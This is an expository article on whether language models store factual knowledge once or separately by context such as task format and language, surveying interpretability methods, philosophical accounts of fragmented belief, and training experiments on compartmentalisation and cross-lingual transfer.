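# Modular and context-dependent storage of knowledge in neural networks

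## What it would mean for a network's knowledge to be divided by context

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually until the network does its task well. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and one that predicts well has learned many facts from the texts it was trained on. Its parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights, without finding it in the prompt. The training procedure does not dictate how the network arranges this knowledge. The network may store a fact once and use it in every context, or store it in several places, each used only in some contexts. Context here means whatever surrounds a query and may affect the answer, such as the format of the task, the language, the topic, a role the user has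 assigned, or the conversation so far.

A user can ask a language model for the capital of France through a sentence to complete ("The capital of France is"), a multiple-choice question with four cities, a question in Swahili, or a question that takes an extra step of inference, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a well-designed database, all four requests would lead to one record. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, write such a fact as a triplet, (France, capital-of, Paris), and call knowledge task-invariant if every format draws on the same source. Four correct answers do not show that a model's knowledge is task-invariant, because the model could have stored the fact separately for each format.

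If a network stores a fact separately for different contexts, changing it in one may not change it in the others. Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon and an engineer corrected the model using a sentence-completion prompt. The model might still answer "Paris" to a multiple-choice question. Attempts to make a model forget something dangerous or private can fail in the same way. Elhelo and colleagues point out that a procedure aimed at one format may leave the knowledge intact in others.

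### The parts of a language model

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual layer as two steps. Attention heads first move information between tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, then transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from it.

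Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the model predicts the next token using only the last token's final vector, so everything relevant has to reach that position. In "The capital of France is", attention has to carry information from the position of "France" to the position of "is", and somewhere along the way the weights have to turn "France" and "capital" into "Paris". The question of storage is which weights do this, and whether the same ones do it for the multiple-choice question.

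Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations, the values that the units take on, vary with the prompt. A context can therefore act only through activations, and through them it can determine which weights matter for the answer.

Studying single neurons reveals only so much, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Under superposition, unrelated features can share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separately trained network meant to separate them by rewriting the activations as a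 sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder is similar but imitates the output of an MLP. The features that either tool finds are not guaranteed to be the ones the model uses, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as candidates that need a causal test.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* presents a way to draw a circuit for a single prompt as an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The method replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute trained to approximate them, so the graph describes the original model only as well as the substitute matches it.

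The two main causal tests are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, the investigator switches off chosen heads and neurons, for instance by setting their activations to zero, and asks "What is the capital of France?" again. If the model no longer answers Paris, the chosen parts were necessary. In activation patching, the investigator runs the intact question and saves the activations of the chosen parts, then replaces "France" with a meaningless placeholder and inserts the saved values during a new run. If the model then answers Paris, those parts carried enough information to supply the answer. Elhelo and colleagues use both tests and also require that the intervention leave unchanged other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats.

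### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that context divides a network's knowledge can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them.

The weakest claim is that parts of the network cluster, meaning that some neurons, features or parameters work together more often than they would by chance. Features for France, Paris, the Seine and Bastille Day would cluster because texts mention these things together. But the same group might become active whenever a query concerns France, whether it appears in a quiz or an essay, in English or in Polish. The group would then depend on the subject of the query and not on its context. Context gating also requires that a signal from the context determine which parts of the network are active or have an effect.

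A cluster of neurons is a module only if one can remove or change it with little effect on the rest of the network, and gating by context doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that a group of neurons is active on multiple-choice questions and inactive on ordinary prose. Because of superposition, the same neurons might also be active on computer code, where they represent quite different features. The format of the text controls them in both cases, but removing them to eliminate the quiz knowledge would also damage the model's programming ability.

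A model may still combine knowledge stored in truly separate modules. For example, one removable group of parameters might store facts about the lives of inventors, and another might store facts about capital cities. Removing either group would leave the model able to answer every plain question about the other topic. But if asked for the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born, the intact model would get Sweden from the first group and Stockholm from the second. An ablation study that used only single-topic questions would find two clean modules but would not show that the model uses them together.

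The last and strongest claim is that the content of a cluster fails to inform the rest. Integration is the degree to which a network can combine stored items, and to which changing one of them changes what follows from it. Low integration is what makes divided knowledge troublesome. It is also the hardest of the four to establish, because testing it takes either questions that need two items at once or a change whose consequences can be traced. It does not depend on the other three. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The information fails to reach a question that needs it, and this can be observed without finding a module.

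### Four pictures of storage

These claims rest on rival views of how a network's weights store a fact. In unified storage, the weights work like a database, and the same set of parameters supplies a fact in every context. If so, once training enables a model to produce a fact in one format, the model should be able to produce it in every other format it already handles competently.

In compartmentalised storage, a network uses separate sets of parameters for the same fact in different contexts. Elhelo and colleagues report evidence of this across task formats. A network with two interchangeable copies of a fact would have redundancy but no division by context, because either copy could answer any query.

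The network may instead hold the fact once and reach it by several access routes, some of which may be missing or weak. An access route is the set of parameters that use a query to retrieve the fact, as distinct from those that hold it. Calderon and colleagues build this distinction into their definitions. They count a model as passing a question or task if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that recreate the passage in which the fact originally appeared. It knows the fact if it passes all four questions about it, two in each direction and in different wordings. Facts that a model encodes but does not know are the "lost keys" of their title, and they find many of these even in models that encode nearly everything in the test. But they measure only behaviour, and a compartmentalised network that had stored the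 fact in one compartment and not in another would produce the same pattern.

A model's route to its knowledge can depend heavily on a single attention head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off one head in the first layer of *Llama-3.2-3B*, a small open model from Meta, lowers the model's average score on four sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions from 52.7 to about 24 per cent. Its score falls by only 1.3 points on school mathematics problems and 0.8 on one set of programming tasks. The head more plausibly helps the model handle the question format than stores the facts, because its input is barely more than the raw tokens, but the scores alone cannot settle this.

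The remaining possibility is overlapping distributed storage, in which each fact is spread over many parameters, each parameter contributes to many facts, and different contexts use different but overlapping subsets of the parameters. This is natural to expect given superposition. Two contexts can then share a fact to varying degrees.

| Picture | Behaviour | Ablation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
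| Unified storage | The model gives the fact in all contexts whose format it can handle, or in none | Removing what serves the fact in one context removes it in all | A change made through one context appears in all |
| Compartmentalised storage | The model may give the fact in one context and lack it, or give a different answer, in another | Removing what serves one context leaves the others intact | The old answer survives in the contexts that the edit did not touch |
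| One store, several access routes | Some contexts fail; those that succeed agree with one another | Removing the store disables every context for one fact; removing a general route disables one context for many facts | A change to the store appears wherever a route works; a change to a route affects one context |
| Overlapping distributed storage | Agreement is partial and higher between similar contexts | Damage spreads by degrees to other contexts and to unrelated facts | The change carries over in part, with side effects elsewhere |

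Of the three columns, behaviour is the least useful for telling the pictures apart. A model with unified storage may still get a multiple-choice question wrong because it favours the first option, and a model with fully separate compartments may answer correctly in every context because training stored the knowledge in each one. Ablation works better, but it can mislead when the network holds interchangeable copies of the same knowledge. Removing one copy then changes nothing, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the removed part was irrelevant.

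Compartments and routes are the hardest pair to tell apart. Removing a route that serves a whole format would hurt many facts at once, which the specificity test of Elhelo and colleagues detects. But a route that led to only one fact from only one format would pass that test. In that case, there is almost no difference between finding a fact and holding it, except when the fact is edited. If a single change downstream of the route alters the answer in every format, the formats share a common store.

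The pictures can each be true of different facts in the same network. A model could store the capital of France once and the capital of Burkina Faso in scattered pieces, so a result for famous facts may not hold for obscure ones.

### Information available for some purposes only

Philosophers ran into the same problem with people. The standard approach models a person's beliefs as a single object, such as a credence function, which assigns a probability to every proposition, and uses that object to explain everything the person does. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan calls such models unified and collects cases that they cannot handle. Lucille, asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, does not know. Asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes. Both questions call for the same piece of information, but a high credence in "Gretl" explains only her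 second reply, and a low credence explains only her first. Lucille resembles a language model that picks Paris from a list but cannot complete the sentence.

In another of Egan's cases, a power cut stops a man's television, and he goes upstairs to check his email on the computer. He knows that the power is out and that computers need power, but he has not put the two together. A third case comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. He behaved sensibly both on the street and on the train, which suggests that he had two maps, each consistent but in conflict with the other, rather than a single contradictory one. Egan therefore describes a believer as having an atlas of several maps and steering by different ones at different times. Formally, a set of pairs replaces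 the single credence function, and each pair joins a credence function to the range of behaviour it guides.

Time and place are not always enough to mark out that range. Egan describes a chess player, Ron, who plays expertly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about chess. Two bodies of information guide him at the same time, one for moving pieces and one for talking. A network could likewise use a fact correctly in one part of an answer and contradict it in another, so in testing, a context has to include both the prompt and what the model is doing with the fact.

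Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent the idea with an access table, which lists conditions on the left and, on the right, the information a subject can immediately use under each. They compare it to a telephone book and a reverse telephone book, which is sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the reverse book lets a reader quickly find who has a given number. In another example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men from a line-up but, working with a police artist, confidently produces a fat, beardless face. The witness could accurately be called confused, but so could a second witness who did the reverse. An access table distinguishes the two by recording which description goes with which task. For a language model, the rows would be the formats, languages and roles in which an investigator asks about Paris.

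Such a table leaves the mechanism open, and Elga and Rayo insist that its rows need not correspond to modules of the mind. Two separate telephone books would give the same table as one book with two indexes. Finding that a model's knowledge varies by context therefore shows fragmentation in this sense, but does not yet show that storage is compartmentalised. Philosophers disagree about the human case too. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival account of why people have limited access to their own information. Schwarz agrees that a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate has a problem of access rather than ignorance, but still calls separate fragments "a crude simplification".

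The philosophical account gives the study of networks a sharper idea of integration. A fact can be available in every context without being well integrated, because each context may have its own copy. A network that stored Paris separately in six compartments would answer correctly in all six, but correcting one copy would leave the other five unchanged. In the power cut example, each item is available for some purpose, but the man still fails to combine them. Changes in belief can also fail to spread. Egan observes that if every new piece of evidence reached every fragment, the fragments would grow alike and the divisions would disappear, so some fragments must miss some updates. People also keep conclusions after giving up the belief from which they drew them. Combining information and spreading a change are therefore separate, and a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

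On this account, a theorist can fit any behaviour without explaining it by positing a separate fragment for each thing a person does. Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions in an access table must be fine enough to capture what the subject does and coarse enough to yield a systematic description. The same problem arises with networks. If every prompt counts as its own context, then every model has context-dependent knowledge, because no two prompts produce exactly the same activations. A claim that a network's knowledge is divided by context is therefore meaningful only if the investigator fixed the contexts beforehand, on grounds other than the results, and the division holds for new prompts within them.

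Dividing knowledge by context can be useful. Egan argues that a mind with some unreliable ways of forming beliefs may do well to keep the resulting beliefs separate, so that errors don't spread to its other beliefs by inference. Division can also save effort. A person driving in Baltimore doesn't need to recall everything she knows about the streets of New Brunswick. Similarly, a network that didn't use its knowledge of French geography while writing code would save computation, provided it could still use that knowledge when the code concerned French cities.

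### When "belief" is a fair word

The concept of belief fits people more comfortably than networks. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes the least demanding test for a model, from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which is that the model believes something if it consistently says so, in some wording, when asked directly. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that because models can tell us the capital of France, we naturally say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. Both arguments rely on direct questions, and knowledge divided by context would appear unified in the answers.

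Herrmann and Levinstein require more, and their conditions apply to the representation inside the network. It should be accurate where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence does not change the verdict and combinations of sentences get sensible verdicts. It should be uniform, working the same way for cities as for numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Uniformity concerns how the network marks a statement as true, not where it stores the facts, so the condition does not rule out belief in a network with compartments. Such a network could store facts about Paris in several places and still register truth along one direction in its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a model may track the truth piecemeal, in which case it has beliefs in some sense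 but no single representation of them.

Other researchers ask whether the word "belief" helps to predict a model's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside the network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes this approach and adds that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, partly because a model readily starts playing a role when given a description of a situation. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France while voicing a character in a novel has not changed its own belief about the capital.

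Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the predictive idea directly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields (whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out) and asked for 16 different responses to every case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number per case, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict others. For the most capable models the prediction ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and for weaker models markedly less often. This is good evidence that one underlying estimate can guide many kinds of output. However, the test covered only judgements about cases described in the prompt, and a model might use a single estimate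 for such a case but still store a fact like the capital of France in several places.

For stored facts, the most useful guidance comes from Elga and Rayo, who ascribe a belief when the subject shows enough of the behaviour that ordinarily goes with it. They reject the principle that to believe something is to have access to it under at least one condition. On that principle, a language model that correctly completed a single prompt with "Paris" would count as believing the fact. If we apply their view to language models, a fact that a model can produce in only one format is parametric knowledge but not yet a belief. The model can fairly be said to believe the fact once it treats it as true in what it says, infers and does, across a range of contexts that the investigator specifies.

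## How training leads a network to store a fact once or several times

The simplest way for context to control which weights matter is to make some units output zero. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

### A gate made of opposed weights

Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of a stimulus x, which lies between −1 and 1, and a context signal, which is 2 in context A and −2 in context B. In A the sum is always positive, so the unit outputs x + 2, and the next layer can recover x by subtracting 2. In B the sum is always negative, so the unit outputs zero. If a second ReLU receives a different stimulus y, in the same range, and the context signal with its signs reversed, then the sum of the two outputs, minus 2, equals x in A and y in B. The network therefore performs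 a different computation in each context with the same weights.

A gate of this kind also affects what the network learns. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. When a ReLU's total is well below zero, a small change in an incoming weight leaves the output at zero, and changing an outgoing weight has no effect because that weight multiplies zero. Errors in context B therefore don't change the weights of a unit that is off in B, so whatever the network learns in B has to go into other units.

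Training can produce such gates without anyone designing them. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained small networks on pictures of a blurred blob. Two extra inputs indicated which of two contexts applied. The network had to predict a reward that depended on the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Each network had a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, and they trained 30 networks from different random starting weights in each condition.

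The solution depended on the size of the starting weights. Networks with large starting weights learned up to ten times faster, but they left the middle layer almost as random as before and mainly adjusted the weights leading out of it. Flesch and colleagues call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, where the starting weights were small, networks reorganised the middle layer to suit the tasks. The weights from the two context inputs became opposed, as in the arithmetic above, and up to about 60 per cent of the units responded in only one context.

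In the rich networks, switching off the units that responded in both contexts did not reduce accuracy, but switching off the context-specific units cut it to about 70 per cent, roughly what a network would score if it applied one compromise rule in both contexts. Removing the units specific to one task impaired only that task, so these groups were modules as well as being gated by context. The lazy networks solved the same problem without this division, and removing either kind of unit had much the same effect. A network can therefore learn a context-dependent task without becoming modular.

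The starting weights seem to determine the role of individual units too. Units that began with strong positive weights from both context inputs tended to remain active in both contexts. Penalizing large weights during training could also move a network from the lazy regime to the rich one. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes a general way to look for such divisions among units, by treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights and checking whether the points form clusters.

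This experiment shows how context can divide a network, but not why a network would learn the same fact twice. The two tasks required different answers to the same picture, so separating them had an obvious benefit, whereas the capital of France is Paris in every context. The networks also received a clean context signal on dedicated inputs, while a language model has to infer the context from the text. Mixture-of-experts models do have a built-in gate, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks.

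### Why two languages may get separate copies

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied this second problem by training transformers with about two million parameters from scratch on facts about an invented world. The facts were the cities and years in which people were born and died. The researchers wrote them in two synthetic languages, using sentence templates made of random words. By default the two languages' templates shared no words, but people, cities and years had the same names in both. The researchers stated some facts in both languages and the rest in only one, and tested whether the model could complete a sentence about a fact in the language where that fact had never appeared. They varied the share of facts stated in both languages, known as parallel data, from 0 to 30 per cent, while keeping the total amount of training text constant.

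Every model learned its facts, completing new wordings in the original language correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. One model transferred the years perfectly but not the cities, although it knew both perfectly in the original language. More parallel data generally improved transfer, even for facts that appeared in only one language, but some transfer occurred without parallel data.

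Blum and colleagues compared activations just before the answer at successive points in training to find out when models that transferred well began to differ from those that transferred poorly. The models that later transferred poorly went through an early phase in which two sentences in the same language produced similar activations even when they stated different facts, but two sentences stating the same fact in different languages did not. The researchers observed this across dozens of models.

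They summarise the pattern in a language unification score. For each parallel fact, let X be the set of activation vectors for its sentences in one language and Y the set for its sentences in the other. Let sim be the average cosine similarity between two sets, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Then

unification score = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X).

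If different wordings of Alice Brown's birthplace have an average similarity of 0.8 within one language and 0.4 across the two, that fact scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language affects the activations no more than changing the wording does. An untrained network also scores about 1, because it doesn't yet distinguish the languages. So when Blum and colleagues use the score to choose a training checkpoint, they multiply it by the model's accuracy within a language.

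Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. A second version, which replaces activations with gradients (the changes each sentence would make to the weights during training), correlated at 0.94. This version relates more directly to storage, because sentences with similar gradients train the same parameters in the same way. The researchers also used the score to pick the best model from random selections of 110 runs, and it did about as well as a small test of cross-language recall. But the share of parallel data also correlated strongly with transfer, so both correlations may partly reflect how much parallel data each model received.

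The researchers attribute the separate storage of facts in each language to a shortcut. Before a model can recall where Alice Brown was born, it can reduce its error by guessing a city that is common in the language of the sentence. The same shortcut works in real text, because Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. When language is both informative (it helps predict the answer) and extractable (the model can easily recognise it), the model learns to represent language before it learns the facts, and then represents the facts separately for each language.

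Blum and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation by changing the training data. To test informativeness, they added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. One made every city and year equally common in both languages, and the other increased the existing differences in frequency. Transfer was consistently worst with the increased differences, and balancing the data improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages. To test extractability, they replaced a tokenizer that treats each word as one token with one that reads single characters, so that the model had to combine several tokens to recognise the language. Transfer was best when both languages were in lower case, and writing the second language's templates in capitals made it worse, although the facts were the same. These experiments are stronger causal evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed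 one property of the data at a time.

The explanation also fits some observations of larger models. Four open models with roughly three to seven billion parameters tended to answer more consistently with their English answers in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. This is weaker support, because languages that share tokens with English often resemble it in other ways.

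Similar activations do not prove that two languages use the same parameters. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examined models that had each learned a single language separately. The researchers fitted a rotation that maps an English model's activations onto those of a model in another language, such as German. They then patched the rotated English activations for a concept into the other model. This changed the output as intended in 66 to 85 per cent of cases across five languages, compared with 76 to 98 per cent for patching within a single model. Two models with no shared weights can therefore arrange concepts in nearly the same way, and so could two compartments of one network. The unification score is less likely to mistake such similarity for shared storage because it compares activations without rotating them first, and its gradient version measures the parameters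 directly. Neither version tests whether removing or editing a fact in one language affects it in the other.

### The cost of learning the same thing several times

The languages in Blum and colleagues' experiment shared names, cities and years, which the models could use to connect them. Howe and Wingate (2026) removed this overlap in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They took English web text and encoded each piece in one of c vocabularies, which they call compartments. The basic vocabulary had 16,384 tokens, so token 500 in the first compartment became token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. The compartments had the same grammar, facts and statistics, but the model started with a separate random vector for every copy of every token. It could discover that all the compartments contained the same language or, at worst, learn English c separate times.

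The results were closer to the worst case. In models with 1.1 million to about a billion parameters, training slowed as c increased. One model with about 42 million parameters and eight compartments needed five times as many steps as its single-compartment counterpart to reach the same loss. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.

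More training did not remove the difference. Howe and Wingate trained the models on about 131 billion tokens, far more than usual for models this small, and the loss still levelled off higher with more compartments. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, two compartments raised the final loss by 0.154 and four raised it by 0.310. This means the model typically gave the correct token about 14 per cent less probability with two compartments and 27 per cent less with four.

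A control experiment suggests that the models were running out of capacity, or room in their parameters for what they had to learn. When the second of two compartments contained Russian, the model's English got worse, much as it did with a second copy of English. When the second compartment contained random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as it did with English alone. The decline therefore came from learning a second set of regularities. This fits the idea that the network stored English more than once, although Howe and Wingate infer the duplication from performance and did not find the copies in the weights.

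Two other experiments showed that a better solution existed. In the first, all copies of a word started with the same vector but could drift apart during training. These models learned as quickly as a single-compartment model and reached the same loss. In the second, the researchers trained a model on one vocabulary and then duplicated its word vectors to create several compartments. Its loss jumped at first but recovered within 2 per cent of the original number of training steps. The network therefore had enough capacity to serve every compartment with shared knowledge, and gradient descent could maintain this solution, but it did not reach this solution from an ordinary random start.

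An obvious remedy is to show the model the same text in two compartments, one after the other, as a translation exercise. The models learned to translate almost perfectly for every value of c. But in the 14.7-million-parameter model, this training did not improve prediction within each compartment until there were eight compartments. The billion-parameter model behaved similarly. With two compartments, its loss rose as the share of translation data grew. With eight, the loss barely changed until translation pairs made up half of the data, and then it fell. A model can therefore translate between two compartments and still store their common content twice, so accurate translation is weak evidence of unified storage.

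Two other interventions also helped only when there were enough compartments. When translation pairs made up three quarters of the data, a stronger penalty on large weights made them effective in the smaller model at six compartments as well as eight. Directly rewarding the model for producing similar activations for the same text in different compartments recovered about five sixths of the lost performance with six or eight compartments, about a quarter with four, and none with two. Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation. A network may gain little from merging two copies but run short of capacity when it has to keep eight.

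Results from an earlier study that used the same duplicated vocabularies, *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024), are consistent with this idea. When a model with 85 million parameters was trained on two copies of English in equal amounts, it predicted text slightly worse than a model trained on only one copy and half as much text. With ten equal copies, it predicted each one better than a model trained only on that copy's share of the data, and about as well as if it had been trained on 1.7 times that share. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may push the network to share what it learns across copies.

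Sharing also increased when one copy dominated. When one copy made up 90 per cent of the data, the model did as well on the rarer copy as a model trained on that copy alone with twice as much text. The gradients for matching sentences in the two copies had an average similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the equal split. The order of training also mattered. In one experiment, the model saw equal amounts of both copies overall, but the first copy dominated the first half of training and the second copy dominated the second half. The model ended up clearly better on the second copy than with an even mixture throughout, and almost as good on the first. Like the experiment with copied word vectors, this shows that the same amounts of data can lead to different degrees of sharing.

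An uneven mixture helped less with real languages than with perfect copies of one language. When the model trained on 90 per cent English and 10 per cent French with separate vocabularies, the English text improved its French only as much as about 5 per cent more French text would have. Letting the languages share tokens raised this figure to 27 per cent, but the advantage disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues also found no evidence that the imbalance made the model's English and French representations more alike.

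### Measuring sharing in natural data

Artificial compartments can also help measure how much two natural forms of text share. Howe and Wingate propose training three models under matched conditions to do this. The first is trained on only one form, which shows what the model can achieve when that form has all of its capacity. The second is trained on both forms with a common vocabulary, as usual. The third is also trained on both, but with a separate vocabulary for each, so the two forms have no tokens in common.

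Suppose the first model reaches a loss of 3.0 on English and the third a loss of 3.4. If the ordinary model reaches 3.1, its two forms share a lot. If it reaches 3.4, training them together has helped no more than keeping their vocabularies apart. If it reaches 3.6, the two forms interfere with each other in ways that separate vocabularies prevent.

Howe and Wingate applied the comparison to English and Chinese Wikipedia, using models with 87 to 620 million parameters. The ordinary bilingual models performed much more like the models with separate vocabularies than like the English-only models. At this early stage of training, the bilingual models seem to have shared little between the two languages. The researchers draw no conclusion about larger models, partly because the larger models in the experiment were further from fully trained.

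In their other test, which used a single language, they invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them in two formats, short biographies and question-and-answer pairs. The models had 35 million parameters, too few to memorise everything easily. They then measured how often each model recalled the right fact when continuing a biography.

| Training data | Vocabulary | Facts recalled in biographies |
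|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | One | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions | Separate for each format | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions | Shared | 18.8% |

Both models that trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly. Recall in biographies was more than 30 percentage points lower with the shared vocabulary than with separate vocabularies. One might have expected the opposite, because sharing the vocabulary made the names and answers the same tokens in both formats. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats competed for capacity and that the question format took up more of it because its text is less ambiguous.

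This result is hard to reconcile with simple unified storage. The model with the shared vocabulary could give almost any fact in answer to a question, yet it usually failed to give the same fact in a biography, even though it had trained on biographies throughout. It may have stored the facts separately for each format and run out of capacity for the biographies. Or it may have stored each fact once and learned to retrieve it for questions but not for biographies. The accuracies do not distinguish these explanations, but an ablation could.

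The three-run comparison measures only a net effect. Two forms of text could share some knowledge and interfere over the rest, and the model would then perform as if nothing were shared. The comparison also averages over all the text, so it does not identify which facts the model shares between the two forms. Because it requires training three models from scratch, it cannot diagnose an existing model.

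Howe and Wingate used three random seeds (different random starting points) in the biography experiment but trained only one model per condition in the others, so they cannot say how much those other results would vary by chance. The main finding is unlikely to be an accident, because the penalty rises steadily across numbers of compartments and model sizes. The evidence for the translation threshold comes from fewer runs, especially at the largest model size. The compartments are also more sharply separated than natural contexts. English and Swahili texts share numerals and many names, and two formats in the same language share most of their words.

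### Whether larger models share more

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and a larger network might unify knowledge that a small one stores separately. Small experiments on this have had mixed results. Blum and colleagues varied the size of their models from a tenth to ten times the usual number of parameters and found no substantial difference. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, the disadvantage of compartments persisted up to a billion parameters. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, larger models gained more from an uneven mixture of copies and transferred more between English and French.

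For models trained on natural text, the evidence is mostly behavioural, and it is often unclear which language a model learned a fact in. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controlled for this by continuing to train a model on Persian data that did not mention the people and things in the test. Any knowledge of them in Persian then had to come from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9 per cent, compared with a floor of 26.0 per cent without transfer, so some of the English knowledge was available in Persian, but most was not.

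*LiveCLKTBench* (2025), which tests how well models transfer knowledge from one language to another, found that larger models did better in every model family it covered, though the gains shrank as size increased. Size made a clear difference on questions about films and sport but little on those about music, where even small models did well.

Such gains can be misleading, because a larger model also knows more to begin with. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tried to separate the two effects in 20 recent models. To test factual knowledge, they used questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Each model answered every question ten times in that language and ten times in each of the others. They then fitted a straight line through zero to the success rates. Its slope, which they call the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score,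 indicates how much of a model's success in the original language carries over to the others. With a slope of 0.82, a model that always answers a question correctly in the original language would answer it correctly about eight times in ten in another language.

OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters answered 25.4 per cent of the questions correctly in the other languages, compared with 18.0 per cent for its 20-billion-parameter model. But both had a slope of about 0.82, so the larger model knew more facts and carried over about the same proportion of them. That proportion did rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, though much more slowly than their raw accuracy suggested. Bajpai and colleagues think that, across model families, the way developers train a model probably matters more than its size.

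Progress over time also depends on the task. On a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the median score rose from 0.75 in the older group of models to 0.93 in the newer one, and on school mathematics it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Factual recall showed no comparable improvement. It was also the only task in which the writing system made a clear difference. The average score was 79.1 per cent between languages with the same script and 61.7 per cent between languages with different scripts. Blum and colleagues' account predicts this difference, since a distinctive script makes a language easy to recognise. But a different script also changes how names are spelled, and a model may simply fail to match the spellings.

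None of these scores can be used to determine whether a model lacks a fact or has it but fails to retrieve it. Bajpai and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering improved transfer on all three tests, including factual recall, although the models did not visibly translate the whole question into English first. Reasoning does not change the weights, so at least some of the facts a model had failed to give in another language must already have been available from its parameters.

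## Testing in behaviour whether a fact known in one context is known in others

A model that correctly completes "The capital of France is" but picks Lyon in a multiple-choice question may have stored the fact for one format only, or it may just be bad at multiple choice. Testing one fact cannot show which explanation is right, but testing many helps. A weakness at multiple choice should lower the model's multiple-choice scores across all the facts, whereas separate storage could leave some facts available only in sentence completions and others only in multiple choice.

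### Crossing facts with contexts

An investigator can record the model's answers in a table, with a row for each fact and a column for each context in which it is asked. The facts should be ones that the model gets right in at least one context, since a fact it lacks everywhere can't show whether its knowledge depends on context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, show how missing knowledge can look like an effect of context. They told 31 language models a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. When the falsehood concerned the author of a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true author. This could suggest that the prompt had overridden what they had learned, but several of them scored 0 per cent on authors even without the falsehood.

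Selecting facts by the model's own answers can make its knowledge look more context-dependent than it is. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, in both English and Hindi. If the investigator keeps only the questions the model happened to get right in English, the model will score 100 per cent on them in English and about 50 per cent in Hindi, although it is equally good in both. Investigators can avoid this bias by selecting facts using one set of answers and scoring the model on another.

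Each cell also needs several wordings. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question, with nothing else changed, altered how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. Wording probably matters less when the prompt contains no falsehood, but an investigator who used one wording per cell could still mistake an effect of wording for an effect of context.

The scores then need a correction for guessing. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and c is the probability of getting it by chance, the corrected score is

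(p − c) / (1 − c).

With four options, c is 0.25, so a probability of 0.70 becomes a score of 0.60. On a true-or-false question, the same score requires a probability of 0.80. Some models are also biased towards the first option or the answer "True". To cancel out this bias, the investigator can put the correct answer in each position in turn and pair each true statement with a false one.

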